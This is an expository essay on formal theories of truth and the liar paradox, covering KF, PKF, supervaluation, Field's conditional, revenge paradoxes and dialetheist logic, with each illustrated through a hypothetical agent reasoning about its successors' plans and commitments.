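Countdowns support a kind of induction. Suppose that a state meets a standard whenever all its possible successors do, and that the successors follow a countdown. Then every state meets the standard. Logicians call this transfinite induction. Peano arithmetic can justify it for every ordinal below ε0, provided that the standard is arithmetical. KF and PKF go further:

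| Kind of standard | PKF justifies induction for | KF justifies induction for |
|---|---|---|
| stated with "true" | every ordinal below ω^ω | every ordinal below ε0 |
| purely arithmetical | every ordinal below φ_ω(0) | every ordinal below φ_ε0(0) |

The symbol φ stands for a sequence of functions on ordinals. The first, φ_0, takes α to ω^α, and each later function lists the ordinals that all earlier ones leave unchanged. So φ_1(0) is ε0, φ_2(0) is far larger, and φ_ω(0) is larger than φ_n(0) for every whole number n. KF's ordinal, φ_ε0(0), is far larger still. KF proves concrete statements of arithmetic that PKF cannot, such as the statement that PKF is consistent.

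Halbach and Nicolai traced the gap to induction for sentences that contain "true". When they restricted induction in both theories to sentences without "true", and added two technical axioms that PKF then needs, the gap disappeared. The restricted PKF proves A exactly when the restricted KF proves "A is true", and neither proves any arithmetic beyond Peano arithmetic.

Brocci and Leigh describe a similar effect for the T-scheme restricted to sentences in which "true" stands under an even number of negations. The restricted scheme proves no new arithmetical theorems until induction covers formulas containing "true", and then it proves the same arithmetical theorems as KF.

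PKF allows induction for formulas containing "true", but only as a rule: if A(n+1) follows from A(n), then every A(n) follows from A(0). The usual one-sentence version, "if A(0), and if A(n) implies A(n+1) for every n, then A(n) for every n", is unsound in PKF's logic. The difference matters for a method Gerhard Gentzen used to prove induction for long countdowns. *Nonclassical truth with classical strength* (Fischer, Nicolai and Dopico Fernandez, 2020) presents this method in detail.

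Suppose that a property A holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones. Gentzen's method defines a new property A⁺, which holds of θ if this conditional is true for every ordinal ξ: if A holds everywhere below ξ, then A holds everywhere below ξ + ω^θ. One can prove that A⁺ also holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones. If induction up to α works for A⁺, then A⁺ holds of α, and setting ξ to 0 shows that A holds everywhere below ω^α. Repeating the method extends induction in KF from ω to ω^ω, then to ω^(ω^ω), and so on towards ε0. The method fails in PKF because A⁺ contains a conditional, which may have no truth value if A involves truth.

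### Is the price too high?

Some defenders of nonclassical logic, including Hartry Field, think the restriction does little harm. They argue that mathematics and science do not use the word "true", so we can keep classical logic in those fields and give it up only for truth. Halbach and Nicolai reply that the restriction damages mathematics itself. Induction is a mathematical principle, and people apply it to any vocabulary, including a physicist's statements about particles, without asking for a new justification. If PKF were right, truth would be the only subject where they could not do this.

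The loss also includes statements that do not mention truth, since KF proves more arithmetic than PKF. Halbach and Nicolai argue that these extra theorems still count as arithmetic even if their proofs need "true", just as a claim still belongs to physics when its proof needs mathematics. They concede that their argument will not persuade anyone who thinks classical logic is wrong about truth, since that person would say the lost inductions were never valid. The argument is aimed at people who accept classical logic and consider an exception for truth negligible.

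The loss is real, but an agent might not run into it often, because PKF still handles any fixed number of counters, which covers most plans that a designer would write down. The missing conditionals will probably cause trouble sooner. KF avoids both problems, but it proves some sentences that it also proves untrue.

### Attempts to recover the strength

Field has proposed adding a predicate for "classicality" to PKF. This predicate differs from the determinacy operator that Field uses to describe the liar's status. Fischer and colleagues report that the enlarged theory is as strong as KF. A nonclassical theory of truth can therefore match KF's strength, but this one requires an additional basic notion.

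Fischer and colleagues add a better conditional, taken from Hannes Leitgeb's logic HYPE, and interpret it by comparing fixed points. "If A, then B" holds at a fixed point when every fixed point that extends it and makes A true also makes B true. "If L, then L" therefore holds at every fixed point. So does "if Acceptable(1), then Acceptable(0)" for the endlessly harmless agent, because the two sentences have the same status in every fixed point.

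With this conditional, Gentzen's method works again, and the theory reaches KF's ordinal φ_ε0(0). It also proves the T-scheme for every sentence that does not contain the new conditional. "True" applies only to these sentences, so an agent can reason with the new conditional but cannot call sentences containing it true. According to Leitgeb, a claim about truth concerns one fixed point while a conditional concerns many, so applying "true" to a conditional would mix two kinds of evaluation.

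The logician William Reinhardt suggested in the 1980s using KF only as an instrument. The agent would reason in KF but accept a sentence A only if KF proves "A is true". It would discard L, because KF does not prove that L is true. Reinhardt took the idea from David Hilbert, who had hoped to justify powerful mathematics as a tool for reaching conclusions that were acceptable on simpler grounds. This leaves open whether the agent can justify reasoning in KF by its own standards.

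Halbach and Horsten argued in 2006 that it cannot. KF's proofs use general axioms such as "for every sentence A, 'not not A' is true if and only if A is true", and KF does not prove that this axiom is true. Castaldo and Stern respond that one should look at inferences instead of sentences. They count an inference as acceptable if KF proves that whenever all its premises are true, at least one of its conclusions is true. They show that every acceptable inference has a KF derivation in which each line is itself an acceptable inference.

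This result is less reassuring than it sounds. Castaldo and Stern construct the derivation by attaching the premises and conclusions of the target inference to every line, so each line is acceptable simply because the target inference is. They acknowledge that someone who reasons nonclassically could accept each line without being able to follow the reasoning.

Castaldo and Stern's more important result is that PKF yields exactly the acceptable inferences of KF if one adds transfinite induction for all ordinals below ε0, including for sentences that contain "true". Nicolai had earlier shown the same for sentences rather than inferences. So the programme succeeds if the agent may assume that much induction. Castaldo and Stern think this is reasonable if the agent already has classical mathematics, but not if the theory of truth is supposed to help justify mathematics. Halbach and Nicolai objected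 to PKF because it cannot prove this induction, so adding it as an assumption makes up for the weakness but does not answer their objection.

### Supervaluation: true however one fills the gaps

Another response keeps the laws of classical logic true even for sentences like L. Kripke suggested doing this by applying supervaluation to the word "true", considering ways of filling the word's gaps instead of possible futures.

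Suppose "true" has extension X at some stage. A completion is an extension X′ that contains everything in X, with every sentence outside X′ untrue. Every sentence therefore has an ordinary truth value in a completion. The extension at the next stage consists of the sentences that are true in every admissible completion. If X grows, fewer completions remain, so no sentence is removed, and the stages reach a fixed point as before.

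*Supervaluation-Style Truth Revisited* (Dopico, Nicolai and Stern, 2025) lists four tests of which completions are admissible. The most lenient admits all of them. Another excludes any completion X′ that contains a sentence whose negation is in X. A stricter test excludes any X′ that contains both a sentence A and "not A", and the strictest requires X′ to contain exactly one of the two for every sentence A.

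L is true in a completion that leaves L out and false in one that includes it. So as long as both kinds of completion are admissible, neither L nor "not L" enters the extension. But "L or not L" does, because it is true in every completion. The same holds for "if L, then L" and for every sentence of the form "A or not A".

The drawback is that a true disjunction may have no true disjunct. Suppose the agent must send one report if it keeps commitment (c) and another if it does not. "The first report is the right one or the second is" is true, but neither disjunct is true. The agent therefore knows that one of the reports is right but has no grounds for sending either. Similarly, the claim that some state has a property may be true without being true of any particular state.

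Supervaluation makes up for this with deductive strength. Dopico notes that VF, a set of axioms for supervaluational truth that Andrea Cantini published in 1990, is as strong as ID₁. ID₁ adds to arithmetic the least fixed points of monotone steps like Kripke's. It is much stronger than KF and goes beyond predicative mathematics, which avoids defining an object by reference to a totality that contains it. Brocci and Leigh's theory with circular proofs proves the same arithmetical theorems as ID₁, so a theory can reach this strength without supervaluation.

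Halbach conjectured in 2000 that no compositional theory of truth goes beyond predicative mathematics. A theory is compositional if it settles the truth of a compound sentence from the truth of its parts. KF and VF fit the conjecture, but Dopico's 2025 results may refute it. He considers completions in intuitionistic logic, which lacks excluded middle, the law that "A or not A" holds for every A. He interprets sentences in structures of linked states, where "A or B" holds at a state only if A or B already holds there. One version of his theory is as strong as the intuitionistic version of ID₁ and as compositional as KF, so a true disjunction always has a true disjunct. Dopico leaves the philosophical consequences for later work. An agent using this theory regains the link between a disjunction and its parts but loses excluded middle, which was the main reason for using supervaluation.

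The other 2025 paper is about whether axioms can describe supervaluational truth exactly. The interpretations of KF over the whole numbers are exactly Kripke's fixed points. Dopico and colleagues explain that no axioms match the supervaluational fixed points in this way, because the definition of those fixed points quantifies over all possible completions, which makes it too complex. In 2018 Stern proposed a simpler substitute, which counts as true whatever follows in ordinary logic from the Kleene truths. The 2025 paper, which he co-wrote, contains counterexamples to several of his earlier claims and two repairs.

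One repair keeps Stern's definition, but then every instance of a general claim can be true without the general claim being true. The other restores the step from all instances to the general claim, but allows fixed points that contain unsupported disjunctions. These are disjunctions that have no true disjunct and are not laws of logic or arithmetic. Dopico and colleagues prove lower bounds on the strength of axioms of this second kind, but the bounds leave open how much more the axioms can prove.

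### What the agent can no longer infer

Each approach blocks at least one inference that an agent might want to make about its future.

| Approach | The agent has established | It cannot infer |
|---|---|---|
| KF with the consistency axiom | It will not keep commitment (c). | A successor that reports this speaks truly. |
| PKF | A state meets the standard whenever all its possible successors do, and they follow a countdown of length ω^ω. | Every state meets the standard. (PKF has no general rule for this if the standard mentions truth.) |
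| Truth over HYPE | If state 1 is acceptable, then so is state 0. | A successor that asserts this conditional says something true. |
| KF as an instrument | KF proves that two conclusions of a successor are both true exactly when their conjunction is, whatever the conclusions are. | This general law is itself acceptable. |
| Classical supervaluation | "Either the agent will keep commitment (c) or it will not" is true. | One of these two predictions is true. |
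| Intuitionistic supervaluation | Commitment (c) has a deadline. | By then the agent will either have kept it or not. |

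## What happens when the agent says that a claim has no truth value?

Suppose the agent considers a plan in which every state leaves pressing the button to the next. Under this plan it never presses the button, so "Kept(0)", the claim that the plan fulfils the duty, is ungrounded. The agent should refuse the plan, and its successors would benefit from knowing why. It would be natural for the agent to record "'Kept(0)' has no truth value", but if its language can express this about all of its own sentences, the liar paradox returns.

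### The strengthened liar

In such a language, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence S equivalent to "S is false or S has no truth value". Logicians call S the strengthened liar.

- If S is true, then it is false or has no truth value, and both contradict its being true.
- If S is false, then "S is false" is true, and so is S.
- If S has no truth value, then "S has no truth value" is true. This again makes S true, so it has a truth value after all.

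Kripke's theory avoids this because no formula of its language is true of exactly the sentences without a truth value. If there were such a formula at some fixed point, S would be true there exactly when it is false or has no value, that is, when it is not true. Monotonicity also rules out such a formula, because the formula would have to stop being true of a sentence once a later stage gave that sentence a value.

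In Kripke's language, the agent can come closest to saying that "Kept(0)" has no truth value by writing "neither 'Kept(0)' nor its negation is true". This entry has no truth value either, because "'Kept(0)' is not true" has one only if "Kept(0)" does. *Intuitionism and the liar paradox* (2010) makes the same point about the remark that the liar is not true and not even grounded, which has no truth value in Kripke's scheme even though it sounds like a correct report of his theory. Kripke accepted this limit. He thought people can call the liar untrue only after reflecting on how "true" got its extension, and that they then speak a richer language than the one they describe.

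### How to build a revenge paradox

A revenge paradox is a new paradox built from the notions that a solution uses to classify the old one. *Prolegomenon to future revenge* (Beall, 2007) explains that renaming the category does not prevent it. Suppose the agent marks the liar L as "void". If void sentences are not true, then L is not true, which is equivalent to L itself, so the paradox returns.

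Suppose instead that "void" does not imply "not true". The agent can now mark L consistently, but it must also deal with "this sentence is either not true or void". If this new sentence is not true, then what it claims holds, so it is true, which is a contradiction. So it must be true, and since it is then either not true or void, it must also be void. An agent that refuses every plan with a void compliance claim would then refuse some plans whose compliance claims are true. The same test applies to any other label, such as the mathematician Nik Weaver's "anomalous".

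Beall also gives a general proof. Suppose the language has an operator Fail that is exhaustive, meaning that "A or Fail A" holds for every sentence A, and exclusive, meaning that A and Fail A together imply every sentence. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence M equivalent to Fail(M is true).

1. Either M is true or Fail(M is true). (Fail is exhaustive.)
2. Suppose M is true. By release, M, which amounts to Fail(M is true). Everything follows, because Fail is exclusive.
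3. Suppose instead Fail(M is true). This amounts to M, so by capture M is true. Again everything follows.
4. So everything follows. (Both halves of line 1 lead here.)

Each theory of truth has to block this proof somewhere. Capture fails in KF, and the reasoning by cases in line 4 fails under supervaluation. In Kripke's and Field's theories, "not" is exclusive but not exhaustive. Philosophers who accept true contradictions use a "not" that is exhaustive but not exclusive, and they face a revenge paradox when they try to say that a sentence is *only* true.

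According to Rossi (2019), people typically use revenge arguments to conclude that a theory does not solve the semantic paradoxes in general. Beall thinks they often reach this conclusion too easily. "Has no value in the least fixed point" is a notion from classical set theory, which logicians use to build a model of how "true" might work. The model can still be good even if its own language lacks that notion. Critics have to show that we have, or need, a notion that is both exhaustive and exclusive. An agent that refuses a plan because its compliance claim is ungrounded seems like it might need such a notion.

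### Field's conditional

Field gives the agent a way to describe the liar's status without a general predicate for gaps. *A revenge-immune solution to the semantic paradoxes* (2003) adds a conditional, →, to Kripke's theory so that the T-scheme holds for every sentence. This conditional cannot be monotone. If a monotone connective made "A if and only if B" true when neither A nor B has a value, the biconditional would have to stay true however the gaps were filled, even if A became true and B false.

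Yablo, in *New Grounds for Naïve Truth Theory*, explains how Field assigns values. Write 1 for true, 0 for false and ½ for neither.

1. At stage 0, every conditional has the value ½. Kripke's construction then gives values to the other sentences.
2. At the next stage, A → B gets 1 if A's value at the previous stage was no higher than B's, and 0 if it was higher. Kripke's construction starts afresh from these values. The later stages repeat this.
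3. At a limit stage such as ω, A → B gets 1 if A's value was no higher than B's at every stage from some point on. It gets 0 if A's value was higher at every stage from some point on, and otherwise ½.
4. A sentence's ultimate value is 1 or 0 if it settles on that value for good, and otherwise ½.

A and "A is true" have the same value at every stage, so the conditionals between them settle at 1.

Field needs stages because of sentences like "if this sentence is true, then 0 = 1", a version of Curry's paradox. No single assignment of values can follow the rule in step 2 for this sentence, because the rule would change any value above 0 to 0, and would change 0 to 1. In Field's construction, the sentence's value keeps changing from stage to stage, so its ultimate value is ½.

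The conditional lets Field define "determinately". Physics offers an example of the ordinary notion. According to *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, "heavier than" before Newton "sort of stood for" both "more weighty than" and "more massive than", but did not determinately stand for either. For sentences, Field defines "determinately A", written DA, as

A and (0 = 0 → A).

The conditional in this definition has the value 1 only if A had the value 1 before. L stays at ½, so DL settles at 0 and "L is not determinately true" has the ultimate value 1. If the agent never presses the button, "Kept(0)" also stays at ½, so the agent can record that "Kept(0)" is neither determinately true nor determinately false, and this entry is true.

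The next liar is L₁, which is equivalent to "L₁ is not determinately true". Its values keep changing:

| Stage | L₁ | DL₁ | DDL₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

At stage 1, L₁ is not determinately true because its previous value was ½, so L₁ gets 1. At stage 2, its previous value was 1, so "L₁ is determinately true" amounts to "L₁ is true", and L₁ gets ½, like the ordinary liar.

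L₁ and DL₁ never settle, but DDL₁ settles at 0, so the agent can truly say that L₁ is not *determinately determinately* true. Another liar, L₂, is equivalent to "L₂ is not determinately determinately true", and classifying it takes three uses of D. Field continues beyond the finite levels. At level ω, a sentence counts as determinate if it remains true however many Ds precede it. D can then be applied to that claim too.

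The first level is enough to explain why the agent refuses to postpone the button press forever, but it does not give a rule for all plans. Suppose the agent follows the rule "refuse a plan if its compliance claim is not determinately true", and the compliance claim is L₁. The condition for refusal is then equivalent to L₁, so the agent cannot establish it without going up a level.

Field's conditional can also make claims true when no facts outside those claims support them. Yablo imagines an endless line of people who each say "if I am speaking truly, then so is the person behind me". Suppose that in each state the agent issues a certificate saying "if this certificate is true, then so is the next state's". All the certificates have the value ½ at stage 0, so they all get 1 at stage 1 and keep it. Each certificate depends on the next without end, as the "Acceptable" sentences do, but the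 certificates come out true.

Wording can also change the value at which a sentence settles. "If 0 = 0, then this sentence is true" settles at 0. If we replace "0 = 0" with the logical truth "A → A", the sentence settles at 1, because "A → A" also starts at ½. Yablo objects that there is no better reason to call the second sentence true than to call it false. An agent that allows Field's conditional in its standards might likewise approve a plan with no better reason to approve it than to reject it.

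### Sentences that no level classifies

To go beyond the finite levels, the agent must be able to define longer orderings of levels in its own language. Welch (2012), in *Some Observations on Truth Hierarchies*, calculated how far the agent can go in Field's model. Some sentences settle at 1 or 0 earlier than others, and Field's language has a formula that compares when two sentences settle, so a sentence that settles can serve as the name of a level.

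The levels defined in this way reach every ordinal below a certain countable ordinal, Δ₀. Every sentence that ever settles has settled by Δ₀. Welch proved that no suitable ordering definable in the language gives levels beyond these. He also found sentences that none of the levels classifies, which he calls "ineffable liars". If Q is one of them, "Q is determinately true at this level" has the ultimate value ½ for every level. The agent could truly say that L and L₁ each fail to be determinately true at some level, but it can never truly say this of Q.

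The agent also cannot combine all the levels into one predicate. Field thinks there is no sharp fact about how far the levels extend. Welch found a precise sense in which this is right: one cannot always settle within the language whether a given sentence names a genuine level. But someone who studies the model with classical set theory can see that the levels stop exactly at Δ₀.

Defenders of Field can reply that this is a fact about one model. Welch himself notes that Field uses the model only to prove his principles consistent, and that Field does not claim its set of ultimate truths is important in itself. On this view, "has the ultimate value ½" describes the model, and the agent's own language has no corresponding notion for Q to expose.

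Beall summarises two objections to this defence. Graham Priest argues that unless "has value 1" is a real notion, Field has given no reason to think his logic describes which real arguments are valid. Agustín Rayo and Welch argue that a suitable higher-order language, which can quantify over properties as well as objects, can define the intended interpretation of Field's language. Adding that notion to Field's language would make it inconsistent.

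The second objection matters less for an artificial agent, because its designer can choose a language without the troublesome notion. Priest's objection still matters, because an agent needs some reason to trust its rules of inference. If that reason is that the rules preserve value 1 in the model, the agent relies on a notion that its own language cannot express.

### Does an ungrounded claim say anything?

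Some philosophers think there are no truth-value gaps. *Against Truth-Value Gaps* (Glanzberg 2004) discusses Scott Soames's invented word "smidget", which applies to anyone up to four feet tall and does not apply to anyone of five feet or more. Mr. Smallman is four feet six, so according to Soames "Mr. Smallman is a smidget" is neither true nor false. Soames adds that it would be wrong even to say that the sentence is not true. Glanzberg finds this puzzling, because the assertion is clearly incorrect but nobody may say so. When the agent refuses the plan in Kripke's language, it has the same difficulty.

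Glanzberg's argument starts from Michael Dummett's remark that an account of truth must explain what we use the word "true" for, as well as when we use it. Glanzberg thinks assertion explains what we use it for. In his view, someone who makes an assertion either succeeds in saying something correct or does not, and a third outcome makes no sense. When a claim seems to have no truth value, he thinks either the context settles what the speaker means, or the words express no proposition (the content of an assertion) in that context.

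A plan has just two outcomes, since the agent either adopts it or does not. But a third status for compliance claims is still useful because it affects what to do next. If a claim is false, the agent needs a better plan. If it is ungrounded, the agent's designer may need to restate the standard, for example as "the agent presses the button in some state". Glanzberg can accommodate this third status by treating an ungrounded claim as a failure to express a proposition, so the agent can record that the *sentence* "Kept(0)" expresses none.

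The revenge problem returns with the sentence "this sentence does not express a true proposition". If it expresses no proposition, then it does not express a true one, which is apparently what it says. Contextualists reply that reflecting on the sentence changes the context. In the original context, it expressed no proposition. Once the speaker has concluded this, more propositions are available, and the same words can express a truth about the earlier context. This leads to an endless hierarchy of contexts, somewhat like Tarski's levels of language. Glanzberg (2018), in *Complexity and Hierarchy in Truth Predicates*, defends hierarchies against the common view that a theory of truth should avoid them.

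The agent can then evaluate the plan in one context and refuse it in the next because "Kept(0)" expressed no truth in the first. A general policy is harder to state. Suppose the agent wants all its future states to refuse any plan whose compliance claim expresses no truth in any context. If it can talk about all contexts, it can also form "this sentence expresses no truth in any context", and changing the context no longer helps. Contextualists therefore have to restrict generalisations about contexts, even though a standing policy is supposed to cover every future state.

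### Refusing a plan without denying that it complies

To deny a claim is to assert its negation, whereas to reject it is to refuse to accept it. Field and other paracomplete logicians reject both L and "not L", and they also reject "L or not L". In Field's account, a person can have a low degree of belief in a sentence and in its negation at the same time. The difference matters for the agent's choice of rule:

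- **Refusal by denial:** refuse a plan only after establishing that it does not comply with the standard.
- **Refusal by default:** adopt a plan only after establishing, by a fixed deadline, that it complies. Refuse all others.

An agent that reasons soundly from Kripke's theory cannot establish "not Kept(0)", so only the second rule makes it refuse to postpone the button press forever. The second rule does not mention truth or gaps. It depends on whether the agent has established a claim by the deadline, which is an ordinary fact that the agent can check in its records.

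This rule also handles an attempted revenge paradox. Let N be equivalent to "the agent does not prove N by the deadline". N is a version of the Gödel sentence with a time limit, so if the agent's system is consistent, the agent does not prove N in time, and N is true. The agent refuses a plan whose compliance claim is N, even though N is true. After the deadline, it can check its records and prove N without contradiction.

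Beall's general proof does not work here because "proved by the deadline" does not obey capture, since a sentence can be true without anyone having proved it. "Adopt" and "refuse" can therefore cover every plan and exclude each other without causing a paradox. The agent needs only a rule of action to refuse a plan, not the forbidden predicate.

Tim Maudlin also changes the rule for assertion. As Beall describes it, Maudlin sorts sentences into true, false and ungrounded, and holds that people should assert that the liar sentence is not true even though this assertion is not true either. Under this rule, the agent could record "'Kept(0)' is not true". Maudlin admits that a revenge paradox arises again from the sentence "Maudlin's rules do not permit anyone to assert this sentence", but he considers this a discomfort, not a threat to the coherence of truth.

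An agent that refuses by default responds in the same way to an ungrounded claim, an unfinished calculation and an open future. If its language includes set theory, the agent can sometimes explain which of these it faces. It can prove that "Kept(0)" has no value in the least fixed point of the smaller language in which the designer wrote the standard. This is ordinary mathematics, and it causes no revenge paradox because the statement is about the smaller language, not the one in which the agent makes it. The agent cannot extend the method to every sentence of its full language, so the designer has to keep the standards within the smaller one. The explanation also helps when the default rule is too strict, as it is for an endlessly harmless plan, because the designer can see from it that the standard needs to be restated.

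## What if a claim may be both true and false?

Dialetheism is the view that some contradictions are true. A dialetheist accepts the argument that the liar sentence L is both true and false, rather than looking for a reason to withhold a truth value from it. Logicians call this status a glut. Graham Priest, the view's best-known defender, coined its name with Richard Routley in 1981, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In Bolander's summary, Priest holds that paradoxes of the same kind need the same kind of solution, and that truth-value gaps do not solve all the paradoxes of self-reference.

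Because a contradiction implies everything in classical logic, a dialetheist needs a paraconsistent logic.

### The gap tables with a different middle value

Priest's logic LP (for "logic of paradox") uses the strong Kleene tables, with "both" in place of "no value". For example, if A is both true and false, so is "not A". A gap theorist does not assert a sentence that has no value, since it is not true, but a dialetheist asserts a sentence that is both true and false, since it is at least true. An inference is valid in LP if its conclusion is at least true whenever all its premises are.

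This change reverses the status of several principles. In the table, "if A, then B" is the material conditional, short for "not A, or B".

| Principle | Gap logic | LP |
|---|---|---|
| "A or not A" | fails for L | holds for every sentence |
| "If A, then A" | fails for L | holds for every sentence |
| The T-scheme | fails for L | holds for every sentence |
| From "A and not A", infer any B | valid | invalid |
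| Modus ponens: from A and "if A, then B", infer B | valid | invalid |
| Disjunctive syllogism: from "A or B" and "not A", infer B | valid | invalid |

Modus ponens fails when A is both true and false and B is only false. "Not A" is then also both true and false, so the conditional "not A, or B" is at least true. Both premises are therefore at least true, but the conclusion, B, is not. The same values are a counterexample to disjunctive syllogism.

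Priest (2017), in *What If?*, explains why the T-scheme holds. A material biconditional is at least true if its sides are both at least true or both at least false, and A and "A is true" always meet this condition. Chartier (2011), in *Tarski's Threat to the T-Schema*, adds that some instances of the scheme are also false. The instance for L is one, because each of its sides is both true and false.

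The first eight lines of the liar derivation are therefore correct in LP, including the conclusion that L is both true and not true. Only the last line, which infers an arbitrary sentence, fails. The contradiction does not spread, because changing every "no value" in Kripke's least fixed point to "both" gives a fixed point for LP in which grounded sentences keep their ordinary values. "Snow is green" is still simply false, so it cannot be validly inferred from the contradiction.

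### Conditionals that the agent cannot use

An agent that reasons with gaps can use modus ponens, but it often cannot prove the conditionals it needs. LP gives an agent plenty of conditionals, but the agent cannot rely on modus ponens to draw conclusions from them.

Priest gives the example of someone who believes that everything the Bible says is true and wants to infer one of the things it says. An agent faces the same problem with "everything my successor concludes is true". Suppose the successor concludes that state 1 is harmless. The agent needs modus ponens to infer "'State 1 is harmless' is true", and if it has only the T-scheme, it needs modus ponens again to infer that state 1 is harmless. Adding capture and release as rules of inference, which LP allows, easily repairs the second step. The first step fails only if "my successor concludes that state 1 is harmless" is itself a glut.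 Priest accepts contradictions of this kind about proofs, although this one sounds far-fetched.

*Expressive Limitations and the Liar's Revenge* (Lui, 2019) describes a weaker rule that Beall uses instead. From A and "if A, then B", one may infer "either B, or both A and not A". Someone who rejects contradictions unless there is a special reason to accept them can then usually conclude B.

Priest (2020), in *Metatheory and dialetheism*, treats modus ponens as a default. He argues that an inference is an action, and that a conditional can give a reason for it that unusual circumstances override. A promise to return a weapon is normally a reason to return it, but not if the owner is planning a murder. Likewise, an agent that accepts A and "if A then B" may infer B unless A turns out to be contradictory. A planner, however, may discover the contradiction only after it has acted on B.

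Another option is to add a stronger conditional that does support modus ponens. But if this conditional also obeys contraction, which leads from "if A, then if A, then B" to "if A, then B", the agent can use Curry's sentence, "if this sentence is true, then 0 = 1", to prove that 0 = 1. Dialetheists have designed conditionals without contraction, but Lui reports that Beall later doubted that this was the right approach.

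### Do gaps and gluts differ in practice?

A logic can also allow a claim to be both true and false. First degree entailment, or FDE, has four values: true, false, both (a glut) and neither (a gap). It has fixed points in which L is a gap and others in which L is a glut. *First Degree Entailment, Symmetry and Paradox* (Restall, 2016) describes an operation that turns every gap into a glut and every glut into a gap, and leaves the other values unchanged. FDE therefore gives no reason to prefer gaps to gluts, or gluts to gaps.

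Restall discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Terence Parsons. Someone who cannot decide whether L is a gap or a glut accepts neither L nor "not L". A gap theorist also accepts neither, so the two positions look the same. Restall proves that they accept the same sentences, but says they differ in what they reject. The gap theorist rejects "L and not L", while the undecided person leaves open that it may be true.

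This difference has no effect on an agent that refuses by default, because the rule depends only on what the agent accepts. But a dialetheist agent accepts sentences that are both true and false, so it may adopt plans that the other two refuse.

### An arithmetic that proves its own soundness

Löb's theorem, the source of the Löbian obstacle, prevents a consistent classical arithmetic from proving every instance of its own soundness scheme. Priest's *In Contradiction* (2006) describes inconsistent arithmetics based on LP that prove every instance of their own soundness scheme.

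We can construct such an arithmetic by treating all numbers from some point on, say one million, as the same number. Every truth of ordinary arithmetic remains at least true, but some become false as well. For instance, "1,000,000 = 1,000,001" is now both true and false, while "0 = 1" is still simply false. Only finitely many different numbers remain, so a program can determine which sentences are at least true. Let Y be the theory consisting of these sentences. Ordinary arithmetic therefore has a formula for "provable in Y".

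Priest's proof that Y contains the soundness scheme is short. Take any sentence A.

1. If Y proves A, then it proves "A is not provable in Y, or A".
2. If Y does not prove A, then "A is not provable in Y" is a truth of ordinary arithmetic. Y contains all of these, so again it proves "A is not provable in Y, or A".
3. In both cases, Y proves the material conditional "if A is provable in Y, then A".

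Priest adds that an arithmetic based on LP can also have its own truth predicate, with capture and release as rules.

But without modus ponens, the scheme is of little use to an agent. Let A be "0 = 1 and 0 = 1 and ...", repeated until its code number exceeds one million. Y does not prove A. However, Y treats A's code and the code of some long theorem as the same number, so it proves "A is provable in Y". It also proves "if A is provable in Y, then A". If modus ponens were valid, Y would prove that 0 = 1. Starting the merger at a larger number doesn't help, because there are always longer sentences.

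An agent that uses modus ponens as a default would avoid this mistake, since Y also proves that A is not provable. But its safety would then depend on this second proof. Its proof of the soundness scheme would give it no reason to believe what its successor proves.

Priest argues separately that arithmetic really is inconsistent. His argument uses the sentence "this sentence has no proof", where "proof" has the informal sense of any argument by which mathematicians establish that something is true.

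1. Whatever has a proof is true. This is part of what "proof" means, so it is itself provable.
2. If the sentence had a proof, it would be true, and so it would have no proof. Therefore it has no proof.
3. Steps 1 and 2 prove the sentence. Therefore it has a proof.

To bring this contradiction into arithmetic, Priest argues that people with finite brains can learn and recognise proofs only if some set of rules generates those proofs. Arithmetic can then express "has a proof" by describing the rules. His argument needs the same rules to describe what people accept and never lead to a falsehood, and this is its weak point. A finite brain may well follow rules, but those rules could be unsound, and then step 1 would be false of them.

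In *Incompleteness and inconsistency*, Shapiro (2002) tried to improve the argument by removing the informal notion of proof. He added Priest's semantics and a truth predicate to Peano arithmetic, and argued that the resulting system proves its own Gödel sentence and its own soundness. (He has since corrected errors in the original presentation.) Shapiro considered the consequences "a bitter pill". A dialetheist who accepts the system must hold that some number both is and is not the code of a certain proof. A machine can check whether something is a proof, so the contradictions extend to the simplest calculations.

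Priest accepts that a claim may be both true and false. If the proof has code 37, then the number in question may be both equal and unequal to 37, as can happen in inconsistent arithmetics. Verifying a sentence and verifying its negation are separate tasks in LP, so doing one does not rule out doing the other. He adds that marks on paper need not share the contradictory properties of the abstract proof they represent.

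An agent that checks its successor's proofs needs a pass to rule out a fail for the same proof. On Priest's view, the arithmetic does not guarantee this. The agent can still rely on its checker to print "pass" or "fail" but not both, but then its trust depends on the consistency of a physical record.

### Saying that a claim is only true

An agent that uses LP will want to separate claims that are just true from those that are also false, but the obvious way to say that a claim is just true does not rule out that it is also false. Suppose "A is just true" means "A is true, and 'not A' is not true". If A is L, each half of this sentence is both true and false, so the whole is too. The agent can therefore assert that L is just true, even though L is also false.

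Priest replies that no wording can force a claim to be consistent. A classical logician who asserts "not A" can still assert A, though this commits them to every claim. A dialetheist can take on the same commitment by asserting "if A, then everything is true", provided the conditional supports modus ponens. They can also reject A without asserting "not A".

In 2004 Shapiro objected that a rejection cannot be part of a longer sentence, such as "if Karl is mistaken, then ...". Priest answers that "Karl is mistaken" already has the right content, even though it does not rule out that Karl is also right. This may be enough for conversation, but an agent with a rule like "if the claim is just true, then wait" needs a condition that distinguishes a claim that is just true from one that is both true and false.

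Suppose the designer adds an operator J, where J(A) is just true if A is just true, and just false otherwise. The usual revenge construction then yields a sentence K, "K is not just true". If K is just true, it is false. If K is both true and false, or just false, then it is not just true, which makes K just true.

Whether the theory survives K depends on how K refers to itself. Lui finds that if only a material biconditional connects K with "K is not just true", K can be both true and false and the theory survives, but the theory fails if K contains a name for itself. Priest notes that ordinary arithmetic, with just successor, addition and multiplication, provides only a biconditional for the liar. But an agent that manipulates its own code would probably have a symbol for filling the blank in a formula, and with this it can construct the K that contains a name for itself.

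Lui prefers strict-tolerant logic, which keeps LP's three values but changes the test for a valid inference. A sentence is strictly true if it is true and not false, and tolerantly true if it is true, whether or not it is also false. An inference is valid if its conclusion is tolerantly true whenever all its premises are strictly true. Modus ponens is valid again. So is the inference from a contradiction to any sentence, since no contradiction is strictly true.

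The agent can prove "L and not L", which is tolerantly true, and every sentence follows from "L and not L". Yet the agent cannot combine these two steps to prove every sentence, because the second is reliable only if its premise is strictly true. A version of K that is semantically equivalent to "K is not just true" defeats LP but, according to Lui, not this theory. The theory still fails if K contains its own name.

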